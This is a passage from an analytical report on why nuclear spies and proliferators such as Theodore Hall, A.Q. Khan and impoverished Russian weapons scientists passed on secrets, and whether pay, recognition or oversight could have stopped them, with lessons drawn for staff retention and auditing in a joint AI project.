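In October 1944 nobody had tested an atomic bomb. Hall could not know how long an American monopoly would last, or whether Washington would agree to share control. He also didn't know that the Soviet Union had its own bomb programme, or that Fuchs had been helping it for years. Both facts meant that the monopoly would be shorter than he feared and his help mattered less than he supposed.

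There was more public evidence about Stalin's government, as newspapers had reported the show trials of the 1930s, the pact with Hitler and the attack on Finland. By 1944, however, the Soviet Union was an ally doing much of the fighting against Germany, and a young man of Hall's politics could easily have explained away its earlier record. Weinstein calls Hall's attitude "blind faith".

Hall later took back part of this. In 1997 he wrote that at 19 he had been far too sure of himself and had misjudged the nature of the Soviet state. But he still thought his younger self had "the right end of the stick", and was "by no means ashamed of him". These views are consistent. He could no longer defend his reason for trusting Stalin with the bomb, but his argument against an American monopoly required only that the other state want to survive and be able to hit back, whether or not it was good.

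### Whether a rival made the world safer

The American monopoly lasted from 1945 to 1949. The United States did not use the bomb again after Nagasaki, even when the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin, but Lindorff argues that the danger lay just ahead. He cites declassified documents from the late 1940s that describe plans for a pre-emptive attack on the Soviet Union, using the hundreds of weapons that the United States would have had by 1951. He thinks the Soviet test of August 1949 ended those plans. The documents show that Hall's fear was not absurd, but not that an attack was likely, since military staffs plan for many wars that no government intends to start.

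Albright and Kunstel write that "the crude calculus of history has yet to refute" Hall's view that he reduced the risk of war. That is true, but it is weak support for his view, because nobody can rerun the Cold War without him. The Soviet Union would have built a bomb without his help, so Hall can claim credit only for any added safety from its having one a little sooner.

Mutual fear restrains the stronger side, but having the bomb can also let the weaker side take risks that it would otherwise avoid. Ten months after the first Soviet test, North Korea invaded the South with Stalin's approval. Stalin might have been more cautious if the United States had still been the only country with the bomb. Hall had also assumed that a standoff would lead to a ban on nuclear weapons, as Lindorff concedes in The Nation, but it led to an arms race instead.

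### One person deciding for everyone

Some others on the project had the same worry but did not give the design away. Bohr appealed to Roosevelt. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British mission, resigned, which Lindorff attributes to the exclusion of the Soviet Union. Leo Szilard, who had first conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, petitioned the government.

If ninety-nine of the hundred scientists who know a secret conclude that passing it on would be a mistake, the hundredth can still give it away, and nobody can take it back. The decision therefore tends to fall to whoever is most confident, who may not have the best judgement. Hall consulted one friend of about his own age and politics. He couldn't ask anyone who was likely to disagree without exposing himself. Anyone making this kind of decision in secret faces the same problem, however good the motive.

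In Hall's defence, open attempts to influence nuclear policy achieved little. Bohr's appeal failed, and the FBI started watching him. FAS (1994), the newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, credits the physicists who campaigned for control of the atom with helping to preserve the peace, but acknowledges that they could not prevent the hydrogen bomb or the "endless multiplication" of nuclear weapons. Roosevelt didn't consult the public about the bomb either, but he had been elected and could be voted out, whereas Hall was not accountable to anyone.

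### What might have satisfied him

Unlike someone loyal to a state, who wants it to be stronger whoever is ahead, a person who fears a monopoly has a reason to help a country only while its rival alone has the weapon. Someone motivated by this fear should have seen no further need to help Moscow after the Soviet test, and should have helped the Americans if the Soviet Union had built the weapon first.

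Hall's later conduct doesn't settle which kind of person he was. *Bombshell* suggests that he may have spied again after the war, though Weinstein finds the evidence for this less persuasive than the evidence for his wartime spying. The army withdrew his clearance in 1946, so after that he had few new secrets to give, whether or not he wanted to keep spying.

A higher salary would not have addressed Hall's fear of an American monopoly, because it would not have made the monopoly any less likely. There is also no sign that he was concerned about pay. Kurnakov noted that the army was about to draft Hall, who expected to do the same job in uniform for less money, but neither the cables about Hall nor his published statements record any request by him for money.

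A credible plan to share control of the bomb might have kept Hall from spying, but only if he had known about it. Bohr's appeal to Roosevelt was private, so even if Roosevelt had agreed to it, Hall, a teenager at Los Alamos, would probably have gone on believing that the United States meant to keep the bomb for itself. A joint AI project would have to offer something similar to staff with the same fear, and the people with access to its secrets would need to know about the arrangement and believe that it would last.

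Judging by his 1997 statements, Hall might have accepted international control with inspections. But if he really told Kurnakov that only the Soviet Union could be trusted, he might have seen an international body in which the Americans had a large say as another way of keeping the bomb from the one country he thought deserved it.

### Other spies in the same project

Two days after the cable about Hall, Soviet intelligence in New York reported that Ruth Greenglass had agreed to help recruit her husband, David. David's brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, was to brief her twice before she travelled to Los Alamos. David shared their communism, but he later testified that he had also hero-worshipped Rosenberg and hadn't wanted to let him down.

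Alan Nunn May, who worked in the Anglo-Canadian part of the atomic project, gave a reason closer to Hall's. In his 1946 confession, he said he had wanted to make sure atomic energy was not confined to the United States.

Soviet intelligence was willing to pay, and it adjusted the form of payment to the person. One cable published by the CIA concerns a source whom the translators identify as possibly Harry Dexter White, a senior US Treasury official. One of his contacts thought he would refuse a regular payment but might accept gifts, and another suggested paying for his daughter's education. In March 1945 Moscow authorised bonuses for several American sources, including Rosenberg, along with gifts or cash under "well thought out cover-stories". Sources could therefore accept money and still act from conviction, and the sums paid to atomic spies were small for the risk they ran.

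| Spy | Stated motive | Known payment |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Nunn May | To keep atomic energy from being confined to the United States | A few hundred dollars and some whisky, which he said he took against his will |
| David Greenglass | Communist belief and admiration for his brother-in-law | $500 from Fuchs's courier, Harry Gold, in 1945, and later money to flee the country |
| Julius Rosenberg | None, since he denied spying until his execution; he was a committed communist | A cash bonus in 1945 |

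## A. Q. Khan: nationalism first, then money and prestige

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, transferred much the same expertise twice. In the 1970s he took European designs for enriching uranium home to Pakistan, which used them to make material for nuclear weapons. He did this at some risk to himself and to help his own country, whereas Fuchs and Hall had helped a country they had never lived in. From the late 1980s until 2003 he sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

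### A Pakistani engineer in Amsterdam

Khan was born in 1936 in Bhopal, in British India. Partition in 1947 left his Muslim family on the Indian side of the border, and in 1952 he followed his older brothers to Karachi. He later told his biographer that policemen and railway staff had robbed Muslims on the train and beaten anyone who protested. Pollack (2012), in *The Secret Treachery of A.Q. Khan*, quotes him as saying that the journey made him fully understand why Pakistan's founder had fought so hard for a separate state.

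Khan went to Europe in 1961 to study, first in Berlin and then at Delft in the Netherlands, and married a Dutch woman, Hendrina Reterink. According to Albright's *Peddling Peril*, he wrote letters to Dutch newspapers in 1965 defending Pakistan's part in its war with India. In 1971 India defeated Pakistan in a two-week war, and East Pakistan became Bangladesh. Khan, who was finishing a doctorate in Belgium, said he saw the scenes of surrender "with horror". He also resented Western sympathy for Bangladesh because it portrayed his countrymen as murderers.

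In May 1972 Khan joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for the Dutch partner in Urenco. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had set up Urenco the year before to enrich uranium for power stations, and each relied on the others' security. Urenco's rules required a committee of the three governments to approve any outsider who would see a wide range of its secrets. FDO avoided the committee by estimating that Khan would see only less sensitive material, and his supporters there told security officers that he wanted to settle in the Netherlands. A secret Dutch report later concluded that it was "highly unlikely" that the responsible ministry would have approved him.

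Khan's clearance covered only low-level Dutch information, not British or German material, but his colleagues ignored these limits. He was friendly and useful, and he brought them small presents from his holidays in Pakistan. In 1974, because he read German, FDO had him translate documents in a restricted building at Urenco's Almelo plant, where he could read scores of classified designs and manufacturing papers. He came away with detailed designs for two Dutch centrifuges and one German one.

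### Centrifuges and the firms that make their parts

Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that bombs and most reactors need. A centrifuge is a tube that spins uranium gas very fast, so that heavier molecules drift towards the wall, leaving the gas nearer the middle slightly richer in uranium-235. The gain is small, so a plant passes the gas through a long series of centrifuges. Uranium with 3 or 4% uranium-235 can fuel a power station. If the plant keeps enriching the uranium to 90%, a crude bomb needs only 15 to 20 kilograms of it.

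Drawings alone would not have given Pakistan a working plant. The longer Urenco machines, for example, needed a bellows, a part that keeps the rotor from breaking as it gains speed, and even the best machinists spoiled many of them. Pakistan could not make the special metals such parts required, and it lacked the technicians and equipment to shape them. But Khan's job had taken him to the companies that made these parts for Urenco, so he knew which to approach. He later wrote that making everything at home would have taken so long that the government would have abandoned the project.

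Urenco had also acquired the bellows through a transfer of expertise. Soviet forces captured the Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe at the end of the Second World War and made him work on their centrifuges. When they let him go in 1956, he brought the idea west.

### The letter to Bhutto

India tested its first nuclear device in 1974. That September, Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, offering his help and arguing that the country's survival was at stake. He also complained in the letter that a Pakistani steel mill had not hired him in 1967. Bhutto wrote in the margin, "He seems to be talking sense." S. A. Butt, an official at the Pakistani embassy in Brussels, confirmed that Khan worked on centrifuges, and Khan met Bhutto in Pakistan that December.

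Khan probably volunteered, although that account comes largely from him and from Pakistani officials who had reason to like it. Some Urenco officials suspected instead that Pakistan had recruited him early in his time at FDO and told him to stay there and collect information. Albright takes this suspicion seriously because Butt was looking for helpers and Khan was already making inquiries at Urenco's suppliers in 1974. But Khan could have made those inquiries after the September letter, or to gather something to offer. Pakistan would not have needed to check a spy it already ran, and Dutch investigators in 1979 thought it unlikely that he was a plant.

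For most of 1975 Khan spied from inside FDO. He took home packets of classified drawings and persuaded the firm to let his wife, who had no clearance, translate secret documents. Albright reports that he sent Butt a steady stream of designs and lists of suppliers. FDO moved him to less sensitive work after European firms received Pakistani orders for suspiciously specific parts and officials overheard him asking odd questions at a trade fair in Basel. On 15 December he left with his family, supposedly on holiday, and in January he resigned by post. FDO sent a testimonial wishing him luck, "perhaps for the benefit of your country". Khan also wrote to a colleague, Frits Veerman, asking him to empty Khan's filing cabinet and give the contents to Khan's wife, but Veerman refused.

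The Dutch government did not investigate what Khan might have stolen. It also did not tell Britain and Germany about the breach, although a treaty required it to. Ruud Lubbers, the economics minister at the time, later told Dutch radio that the CIA had asked the Netherlands to let Khan go so that it could follow him, Dawn reported. A former CIA station chief in the Netherlands told Albright that this was false and that he had not even known Khan's name.

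### Whether a Dutch salary could have held him

In *The road to Pakistan's uranium enrichment*, Khan lists what he gave up by leaving: "a good job there with excellent prospects", a Dutch school for his daughters, and his wife's elderly parents, who lived nearby. He says he happened to mention his work to Bhutto during a family holiday in December 1976, and Bhutto asked him to stay. The date is a year too late, and the account omits the letter and the spying. His prospects had also worsened by the time he left, since FDO had just taken him off the centrifuge project. But he had done most of his spying before that, while he still had the good job and could simply have kept it.

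A pay rise would probably not have stopped Khan. Like Fuchs, he spied while drawing a salary, so more money could have affected only his decision to leave, and by then he was escaping suspicion as well as going home. His demands of Pakistan suggest that authority mattered more to him than pay. The Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission first made him an adviser, but he found that its bureaucracy blocked everything. He threatened to leave until the government made the project independent and put him in charge. Even with a promotion, a Dutch firm couldn't have given him a national programme to run or an answer to India's bomb. Khan is a single, unusually ambitious case, so the surveys of Soviet weapons scientists are a better guide to how most researchers respond to pay.

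Bhutto had started towards nuclear weapons before Khan wrote to him, and his officials were already trying to buy a plant from France to separate plutonium. A benefit for Pakistan might have worked where a benefit for Khan would not, but only if it protected the country from India. A share of Urenco's profits or cheap fuel for power stations would not have done so. A firm promise of protection by a great power might have, if Bhutto had believed it, but he would have had good reason to doubt it after the defeat of 1971.

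The rule that FDO evaded would have been a much cheaper defence. The committee would probably have rejected Khan's application if it had seen it. Such a rule also excludes loyal foreigners, which is a serious drawback for any project that depends on scarce experts. Nobody tried to hold Khan to the clearance he had, though FDO could have done so and still kept him.

### What Iran, North Korea and Libya received

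Khan ran Pakistan's enrichment laboratory, which later took his name, from 1976 to 2001. By his own account, the laboratory was making weapons-grade uranium by early 1983. In January 1984 he explained the technology to Libyan officials and offered to sell it, but they thought it was too difficult.

*The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) describes how Khan and his partners gradually turned a network for buying parts into one that sold them. Its main products were the P1, Pakistan's copy of a Dutch centrifuge, and the more advanced P2, a copy of a German one.

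| Customer | What the network supplied or offered | Sums alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | Drawings and sample centrifuges from about 1987; two containers of P1 centrifuges in the mid-1990s; P2 drawings by 1996 | A few million dollars for the first deal, which Khan split with partners |
| Iraq | An offer in 1990 of a bomb design and help with enrichment | $150 million asked; the Gulf War interrupted the talks |
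| North Korea | Centrifuges, drawings and other equipment, mostly from the mid-1990s | Missiles in exchange, and over $3 million said to have gone to Pakistani officers |
| Libya | About 220 P1 centrifuges from 1997, two P2s in 2000, a bomb design, and an order for 10,000 P2s | Unclear, but this was by far the largest order |

The Libyan plant, if finished, could have made enough uranium for more than ten bombs a year. Each P2 centrifuge has roughly 100 different components, so the order required about a million parts. Khan couldn't make them in his own laboratory without someone noticing, so he used a workshop in Malaysia and shipped the parts through Dubai. In October 2003 American and British intelligence had the *BBC China*, a ship carrying centrifuge parts, diverted to Italy. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December and showed inspectors what it had bought, including nearly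 complete drawings of a Chinese warhead, reportedly packed in two shopping bags from a Pakistani clothing shop.

MacCalman (2016), in *A.Q. Khan Nuclear Smuggling Network*, puts the network's prices at millions to hundreds of millions of dollars. Customers didn't always get what they paid for. The P1s that went to Iran were machines Pakistan no longer wanted, and one of Libya's two P2s lacked the coating that protects it from corrosive uranium gas. Scott Kemp, a centrifuge specialist at Princeton, told Pollack that Khan "was consciously selling junk".

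### The letter, the confession and the retraction

On 10 December 2003 a Pakistani newspaper reported the arrest of managers from Khan's laboratory. Khan expected the government to make him a scapegoat, and that day he wrote to his wife telling her what to say if it turned on him. *A Letter Written by A.Q. Khan to His Wife* says that a general asked him and a colleague to give Iran drawings and components, "probably with the blessings" of the politician Benazir Bhutto and the army's General Beg. It also says that General Jehangir Karamat, a former army chief, took $3 million from the North Koreans "through me" and told Khan to supply drawings and machines.

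In a margin note about the Iranian deal, Khan wrote, "Must have got money for it ($1 million)". Pollack reads this as Khan admitting that he took the money himself. But the sentence has no subject and comes straight after the name of a Dr Niazi, the go-between, so Khan may well have meant that Niazi was paid.

On 4 February 2004 Khan confessed on television. He took sole responsibility, said he had acted in good faith, and declared that "there was never ever any kind of authorization for these activities" (quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Closing Pandora's Box*). President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day but kept him under house arrest. Four years later Khan recanted. "I was not involved in any nuclear proliferation," he told Palmer in *Pakistan Scientist Recants Nuke Confession*. In another interview, reported by Dawn, he admitted only to offering Libya and Iran "very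 small advice" about suppliers. He also said the army had drafted the confession and he had insisted only on adding the words about good faith.

None of these statements is reliable on its own. Khan confessed when he needed a pardon and retracted once Musharraf was losing power. The letter predates his house arrest, which would usually make it more credible, but he wrote it expecting trouble and asked his wife to pass its contents to journalists. It is better understood as a defence prepared in advance than as a private admission.

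Khan also repeated claims that were very unlikely to be true. In Arms Control Wonk's *AQ Khan Documents* (2011), the arms-control researcher Jeffrey Lewis examines Khan's claim that the Soviet Union gave North Korea 200 kilograms of plutonium in the mid-1950s. That would have been about two-thirds of the plutonium available from Soviet production in 1955, and studies of the Soviet archives contain no hint of such a gift. Khan had heard the story from a North Korean official, but it also helped him, because he could hardly be blamed for North Korea getting the bomb if it already had one.

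### Money and public honour

The Wilson Center's *Correspondence between the MIC and the Petro Chemical Group* (1990) is the most direct record of a money motive. In this memo, written in October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, Iraqi intelligence officers pass on an offer made in Khan's name and give its motive as "gaining monetary profits for him and the intermediary". The officers were writing at the time and had no reason to protect or discredit Khan. But they were dealing with a middleman, who may have presented the offer as plain business because the Iraqis feared a trap. Khan and the Pakistani government both denied making the offer.

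Pakistan's own investigators concluded around 2000 that Khan was corrupt. They found several expensive houses and $8 million in bank accounts in Pakistan, Dubai and Switzerland, and suspected him of taking a cut from suppliers. Ziauddin (2007), in *The continuing myth of Dr Khan*, argues that Khan would have been among the hundred richest people in the world if he had really run such a business for himself. He thinks the accounts presumably paid for secret purchases that Pakistan couldn't put in its official books, and recalls newspaper reports that they were returned to the government when Khan retired. The investigators compiled their dossier before he retired, so both versions could be partly true. Pervez Hoodbhoy, a Pakistani physicist, told Open Magazine, in *The Instigator*, that Khan was greedy and died with a fortune. Hoodbhoy knew Khan but was also his enemy, because Khan had once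 had him barred from leaving the country.

Pollack thinks Khan craved respect and needed money to buy it, which would explain how he could be both a generous public figure and a private salesman. As a boy, Khan had seen shopkeepers and doctors stand up when his father, a headmaster, walked through the bazaar. As an adult, he put his name on buildings across Pakistan, and his website listed 63 gold medals awarded between 1984 and 2003. A Pakistani intelligence summary says that some of the money from Iran went to his social, educational and welfare projects. His estranged former psychiatrist, Haroon Ahmed, believed he gave so that he could drive down a road and pass a building with his name on it. Aldrich Ames valued money as proof that he wasn't a failure, and Khan seems to have spent it on proof that other people could see.

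Ziauddin objects that Khan already had all the praise anyone could want, because the Pakistani press wrote about him almost daily, but it is doubtful that a desire for praise can be satisfied. A better objection is that Khan didn't stop when Pakistan could honour him openly. The government kept its weapons officially secret until 1998, which plainly frustrated him. In 1987 an Indian journalist provoked him into announcing that Pakistan had the bomb, though Ziauddin maintains that the government planned the leak. Pakistan tested its weapons in 1998, but the sales to Libya continued for another five years.

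According to Ziauddin's summary, a dossier by the International Institute for Strategic Studies suggests that Khan pursued the Libyan deal partly because he felt hurt at losing his laboratory and wanted to show what he could still do. That may help explain why he carried on after his removal in 2001, but it can't explain why he signed the contract in 1997.

### Islam, the West and Pakistan's interests

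In February 2004 Pakistani officials told journalists that Khan had taken money but mainly wanted to help other Islamic nations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pakistani Scientist Admits to Selling Secrets* (2004). The Associated Press' *Founder admits sharing nuclear details* reported that another official blamed "personal greed and ambition". Either explanation suited the government better than the possibility that it had approved the sales.

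Religious solidarity probably played some part, but it doesn't explain Khan's choice of customers well. North Korea isn't Muslim, and he was willing to supply both Iran and Iraq, two Muslim countries that had fought each other for most of the 1980s. He also told investigators that he had never seriously believed the Iranians and Libyans could master the technology. If he meant it, he was selling Muslim governments machines he expected to fail, though he had an obvious reason to play down the danger.

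Hostility to Western control fits better, because all of Khan's known customers were at odds with Washington. In the late 1980s he and his colleagues published articles that expressed contempt for Western export controls and revealed centrifuge details that Western governments kept secret. The articles may also have served as advertising. According to the dossier, he told his interrogators that more nuclear states would draw Western attention away from Pakistan. On that view the sales were still a kind of patriotism, and the North Korean deal did bring Pakistan missiles it badly wanted.

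Pollack argues that the network's unidentified "fourth customer" may have been India, which would greatly weaken the case that Khan acted out of patriotism. India's later centrifuges closely resembled the German design that Khan stole, and Gerhard Wisser, an engineer whose firm supplied Khan's laboratory, also sold equipment to the Indian programme. But nobody has shown that Khan approved a sale to India. He never admitted to a fourth customer, and his partners had copies of the drawings and could have sold them without telling him.

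### Orders, bribes and tolerance

We can infer less about Khan's own motives from deals his government ordered, so it matters how far Pakistani officials were involved. Quartz's *For Islam and against America*, an extract from a book by Hassan Abbas, separates the deals into phases. Abbas thinks Khan's first dealings with Iran followed instructions from General Zia, then Pakistan's military ruler. General Beg, who became army chief in 1988, favoured the spread of nuclear weapons because it would weaken American dominance. By 1993 Beg had retired, and Pakistan and Iran were backing opposite sides in Afghanistan. The army no longer had a reason to help Iran, but Khan continued to do so. The first North Korean deal, around 1994, served the state because Pakistan needed the missiles. Abbas thinks the later North Korean transfers were probably Khan's own doing and the Libyan ones clearly were.

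John Chipman, who headed the institute that produced the dossier, reached a similar view. Dawn quotes him as saying that Khan was both a government representative and an independent businessman, to varying degrees. Benazir Bhutto, who was prime minister for part of this period, told NDTV that the government knew nothing about the transfers.

A letter to Khan from a North Korean official, dated July 1998, might settle part of the question if it is genuine. According to the letter, North Korea paid one Pakistani officer $3 million and gave a second officer half a million dollars and some jewellery. DW's *Nuclear conspiracy* reports that the officers call it a fake, but Western intelligence officials think it is authentic, according to VOA News' *Pakistani Scientist Says N. Korea Paid for Nuclear Technology* (2011). Khan supplied the letter himself to show that senior officers had taken part.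 But a specialist quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Memo from Jon Byong Ho* (2011) points out that parts of it hurt his case. It shows Khan organising the shipments and Pakistan's military intelligence service trying to obstruct them, details he is unlikely to have invented.

The payments also count against the idea that the army ran the trade, because generals would not need bribes to carry out official policy. The evidence best supports a mixture of state approval for some early deals, corrupt permission for others, and a general reluctance to ask questions. Abbas thinks the army did not investigate Khan because it owed him too much for the missiles. When Musharraf finally acted in 2001, he declined to renew Khan's contract but gave him a grander title as a presidential adviser. Khan lost the laboratory but kept his contacts abroad, and the Libyan shipments continued.

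### The Western suppliers

Greed more clearly explains why people supplied the network. Perkovich (2006), in *Inside the A.Q. Khan Network*, discusses the journalist Steve Coll's interviews with some of its main Western members and concludes that money was their central motive. Most of them were already comfortably off.

The suppliers still wanted to sound principled. Peter Griffin, a British supplier, told customs investigators that the world would be safer if everybody had "a big stick" instead of only a few. Theodore Hall had made nearly the same argument against an American monopoly, but Griffin was making money from the trade. Someone may believe his own moral case for spreading a technology, but it is weak evidence of his motive unless he would have acted on it without the profit, as Hall apparently would have. Perkovich treats the suppliers' arguments as excuses, but adds that such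 excuses work because many people do find the nuclear order unfair. That makes other governments less willing to take on the burden of enforcing its rules. Fairer terms might therefore win more help with enforcement even if they did not change any supplier's mind.

Daniel Geiges, a Swiss engineer in South Africa who worked on the Libyan order, kept quiet partly for financial reasons. He began to have doubts three years before retirement, but reporting the work would have meant losing his job, accepting a smaller pension and becoming unemployable. A guaranteed pension might have persuaded him to speak up, and it would have cost far less than trying to buy off Khan.

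### Mahmood and Majeed

Two other Pakistani nuclear scientists, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood and Chaudhry Abdul Majeed, met Osama bin Laden in 2001. Their motives are much less well documented than Khan's. Albright describes Mahmood as a fundamentalist in 1975, when the Atomic Energy Commission put him in charge of its centrifuge project, so religious conviction is a plausible reason for his meeting with bin Laden. But this is an inference from beliefs he held about 25 years earlier, and it doesn't apply to Majeed. The publisher's description of Albright's book says that two top Pakistani scientists met bin Laden regularly to train him in nuclear weaponry, but a blurb is weak evidence for that claim.

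Mahmood's knowledge of centrifuges would have been of little immediate use to al-Qaeda. Libya had a state's money, foreign training and a network ready to make every part, yet six years after signing, it still couldn't assemble a single complete P2 centrifuge from the parts it had ordered. A group without factories could have used general advice, introductions to suppliers, or help with a crude bomb if it had obtained the uranium. Even this limited help would be alarming. But if the motive was religious conviction, a better salary would not have addressed it, and al-Qaeda, unlike a government, could not be held to an agreement by the threat of losing its benefits.

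### Different motives, different remedies

The balance among Khan's motives seems to have changed more than the motives themselves. He already wanted recognition when he complained to Bhutto about the steel mill, and he could still present himself as Pakistan's defender when he dealt with North Korea. But in 1974 he risked a good job for a country that hadn't yet promised him anything, and by 1990 an intermediary was asking Iraq for $150 million in his name. Fuchs, who took almost no money, never made a similar shift.

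Money was more relevant to the second transfer, but paying Khan to stop would have been difficult. He had digital copies of his designs that he could hide and sell again, so anyone paying him could not have verified that he had stopped. He habitually cheated his customers and might have cheated this buyer too. Paying him would also have shown others that they could profit from having something dangerous to sell. If he wanted money mainly for the sake of honour, it's hard to say how much would have been enough.

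Pakistan had already given Khan most of what an employer can offer, including control of his own laboratory, a loosely supervised budget and the standing of a national hero. These rewards probably helped keep him working for Pakistan, but they also made him very hard to audit. A joint AI project that uses prestige and independence to retain its best people could create the same problem, and it would need to keep checking them long after they had proved their loyalty.

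## Soviet and German weapons scientists: cases where pay may have mattered

Unlike Fuchs, Hall and Khan, who were in steady work when they began passing on secrets, many Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s had jobs only in name. Ball and Gerber's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* puts the fall in state funding for Russian science at 75% between 1991 and 1994. In 1996 Vladimir Nechai, who directed Russia's second-largest nuclear research centre, killed himself. According to PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the region, he could no longer bear being unable to help employees who had gone more than five months without wages and were "close to starvation". The Arms Control Association explains that Western governments feared poverty would tempt such people to sell their skills, especially to Iran and North Korea. These governments set up science centres in Russia and Ukraine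 that paid former weapons scientists to do peaceful research. The US had given the two centres $227 million since 1994, according to *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

### What Russian scientists said they would do

The main evidence that these grants worked comes from a survey that Ball and Gerber published in full in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005). In 2002 and 2003, Deborah Ball, a security analyst at the Livermore weapons laboratory, and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin, surveyed 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes. About a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq.

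Half the sample had received Western grants, 12% had applied without success, and 38% had never applied. In a lecture on the results, Ball said that 12% of grant recipients would consider moving to one of the four countries, compared with 25% of everyone else. She gave the overall share as 21%, but two halves at 12% and 25% average 18.5%. Missing answers or a statistical adjustment might explain the difference. Either way, grant recipients were about half as likely to say they would consider moving, which suggests that money can matter.

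Grant recipients may differ from other scientists in ways unrelated to the grant, and Ball and Gerber examined several. Older scientists, women and people living in or near Moscow were less willing to go, while past weapons work made no difference. If the grants had gone mainly to older Muscovites, recipients could have been less willing to go even if the money had no effect. Controlling for age, sex and residence can rule that out, but it can't account for differences in outlook that a questionnaire measures badly. For example, a biologist who already hoped to work with Americans was more likely to apply for an American grant and probably less attracted by a job in North Korea.

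Scientists who applied for Western money and were turned down would make a better comparison than those who never applied, since they also wanted the money. But Ball's 25% covers both groups, and only about 70 scientists were turned down, too few for a precise estimate.

Recipients also had a reason to give a reassuring answer. The State Department's programme for the Moscow science centre paid for the survey to evaluate its own work. A scientist who knew or guessed this might have feared that admitting an interest in Iran would hurt the chance of another grant.

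According to a 2005 conference paper on the survey, grants from Russian sources did not reduce willingness to leave, which is hard to explain if Western grants worked purely by relieving hardship. Western grants may have been larger or more reliable. They also brought foreign colleagues and a place in international science, which a scientist might have been more reluctant to lose than the income. Or perhaps they went to people who already leaned towards the West. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. If contact with foreign colleagues was the main reason the grants worked, an inclusion payment without collaboration would achieve much less.

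### A better test of what grants do

The financier George Soros paid for an earlier grant programme that avoids much of the selection problem. In 1993 his foundation gave $500, about a year's salary, to each applicant who had published at least three papers in qualifying journals since 1988 and met a few other simple conditions. Ganguli (2011), in *Saving Soviet Science*, compared scientists on either side of this cutoff. For example, a scientist with papers in 1988, 1991 and 1992 qualified, but would not have if the first of these had appeared in 1987. Two scientists who differed only in this way were probably similar in ambition and ability, so a later difference in their careers is probably due to the grant.

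Ganguli found that the grants more than doubled publications among scientists near the cutoff. They also raised the share still publishing between 1998 and 2002 by about 40 percentage points, from a base of 50%. Almost all of the effect on staying in science was among scientists outside Moscow, who had fewer other sources of money. This supports the idea that pay matters most to people with few alternatives.

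The results for emigration are less clear, with no significant effect from the grants overall. Among Moscow scientists who went on publishing, the grants reduced emigration by 32 percentage points, but an estimate for one subgroup should be treated with caution. A second grant gave the research teams of the most highly rated scientists $1,000 to share. It seems to have made it easier for the team leaders to emigrate, probably by keeping them productive enough to attract foreign employers. Ganguli had expected that money might either reduce or increase emigration, because $500 could support a scientist at home or pay for a plane ticket.

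*Proliferation concerns in the Russian closed nuclear weapons complex cities* (2004), a dissertation on migration in 33 Russian regions, provides similar counter-evidence. It links higher incomes to more people leaving a region and warns that raising incomes in the closed nuclear cities could backfire. But the regional averages cover all residents, so they are weak evidence about weapons experts.

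Ganguli's study shows that a modest sum can change what an impoverished scientist does with his career. That makes it more plausible that grants caused at least part of the gap in Ball and Gerber's survey. The study doesn't directly confirm their result, because the Soros grants went to basic researchers and Ganguli identified emigrants by the foreign addresses on their papers. A scientist who joined a secret weapons programme abroad would probably have stopped publishing, and Ganguli would have counted him as having left science.

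### Willingness and actual departures

A scientist who says he would consider a job in Iran has not committed to taking one. He would still need an offer, a way past the security services and a willingness to live there, possibly without his family. The clearest attempt at a mass departure came in 1992, when the authorities took a group of missile experts from the city of Miass off a plane at a Moscow airport before it left for North Korea. The introduction to Tikhonov's *Russia's Nuclear and Missile Complex* (2001) calls this the only known attempt by a large group and says no concrete evidence of other emigration had emerged.

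The true number was probably higher. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, thought several hundred Russian researchers were working on temporary contracts in countries of concern in 1996, though not necessarily on weapons. Many forms of transfer also don't require emigration, so someone could teach Iranian students in Russia and still truthfully tell Ball and Gerber that he had no wish to live in Iran. Russia closed a training course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg in 1998, and Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe such training as a growing part of the problem.

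Ball and Gerber also missed an important group, scientists at the Ministry of Atomic Energy's institutes, because the ministry refused them access. Tikhonov, a Russian sociologist, surveyed nuclear and missile specialists. In five nuclear cities, more than 62% of employees earned under $50 a month, and 14% of experts wanted to work abroad. One respondent didn't care where the money came from, explaining, "I will be working, not robbing or killing." At three missile enterprises, 25% wanted to emigrate and 21% said they would work in another country's military complex.

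Poverty had forced only 28% of the missile experts to take second jobs, compared with 58% of the nuclear experts, yet the missile experts were keener to leave. This complicates the link between hardship and wanting to emigrate. The nuclear cities were more isolated, and outsiders needed a pass to enter them, so people there may have thought less about emigrating because it seemed unattainable. Between 40% and 55% of the missile specialists also thought they should earn two or three times as much, and feeling underpaid can make people want to leave even when they aren't destitute.

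### Loyalty as a reason to stay

In 1992, newspapers predicted a mass exodus of weapons scientists that did not happen. Schweitzer, who visited Russian institutes to arrange joint research, believed that most scientists stayed out of loyalty to Russia and their institutes and because they knew the harm their knowledge could do in the wrong hands. Representatives of Middle Eastern countries approached some Moscow physicists who were repairing video recorders and car electronics to survive, and the physicists said they had turned the offers down. Iranian recruiters reportedly offered biologists $5,000 a month, about a hundred times what many of the nuclear workers in Tikhonov's survey earned.

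People are more likely to tell a visiting American that they refused such an offer than that they accepted one. But Ball and Gerber's respondents also tended to put Russia's national interests above their own. A majority even approved of controls on weapons researchers' right to work abroad. Some of them were therefore supporting limits on their own freedom at a time when leaving could have made them much richer.

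Soviet weapons scientists had reasons besides loyalty not to sell their expertise abroad. In the early 1990s almost everyone expected the crisis to last only a few years, so a scientist might have put up with it to keep his post. Biologists who wanted to stay at the front of their field had little to gain from a poorly equipped laboratory in the Middle East. Others could earn a living as traders without leaving home. Parachini, Mosher and colleagues (2005), in an assessment for the RAND Corporation, argue that a simple model of supply and demand leaves out the barriers and disincentives that kept such sales rare.

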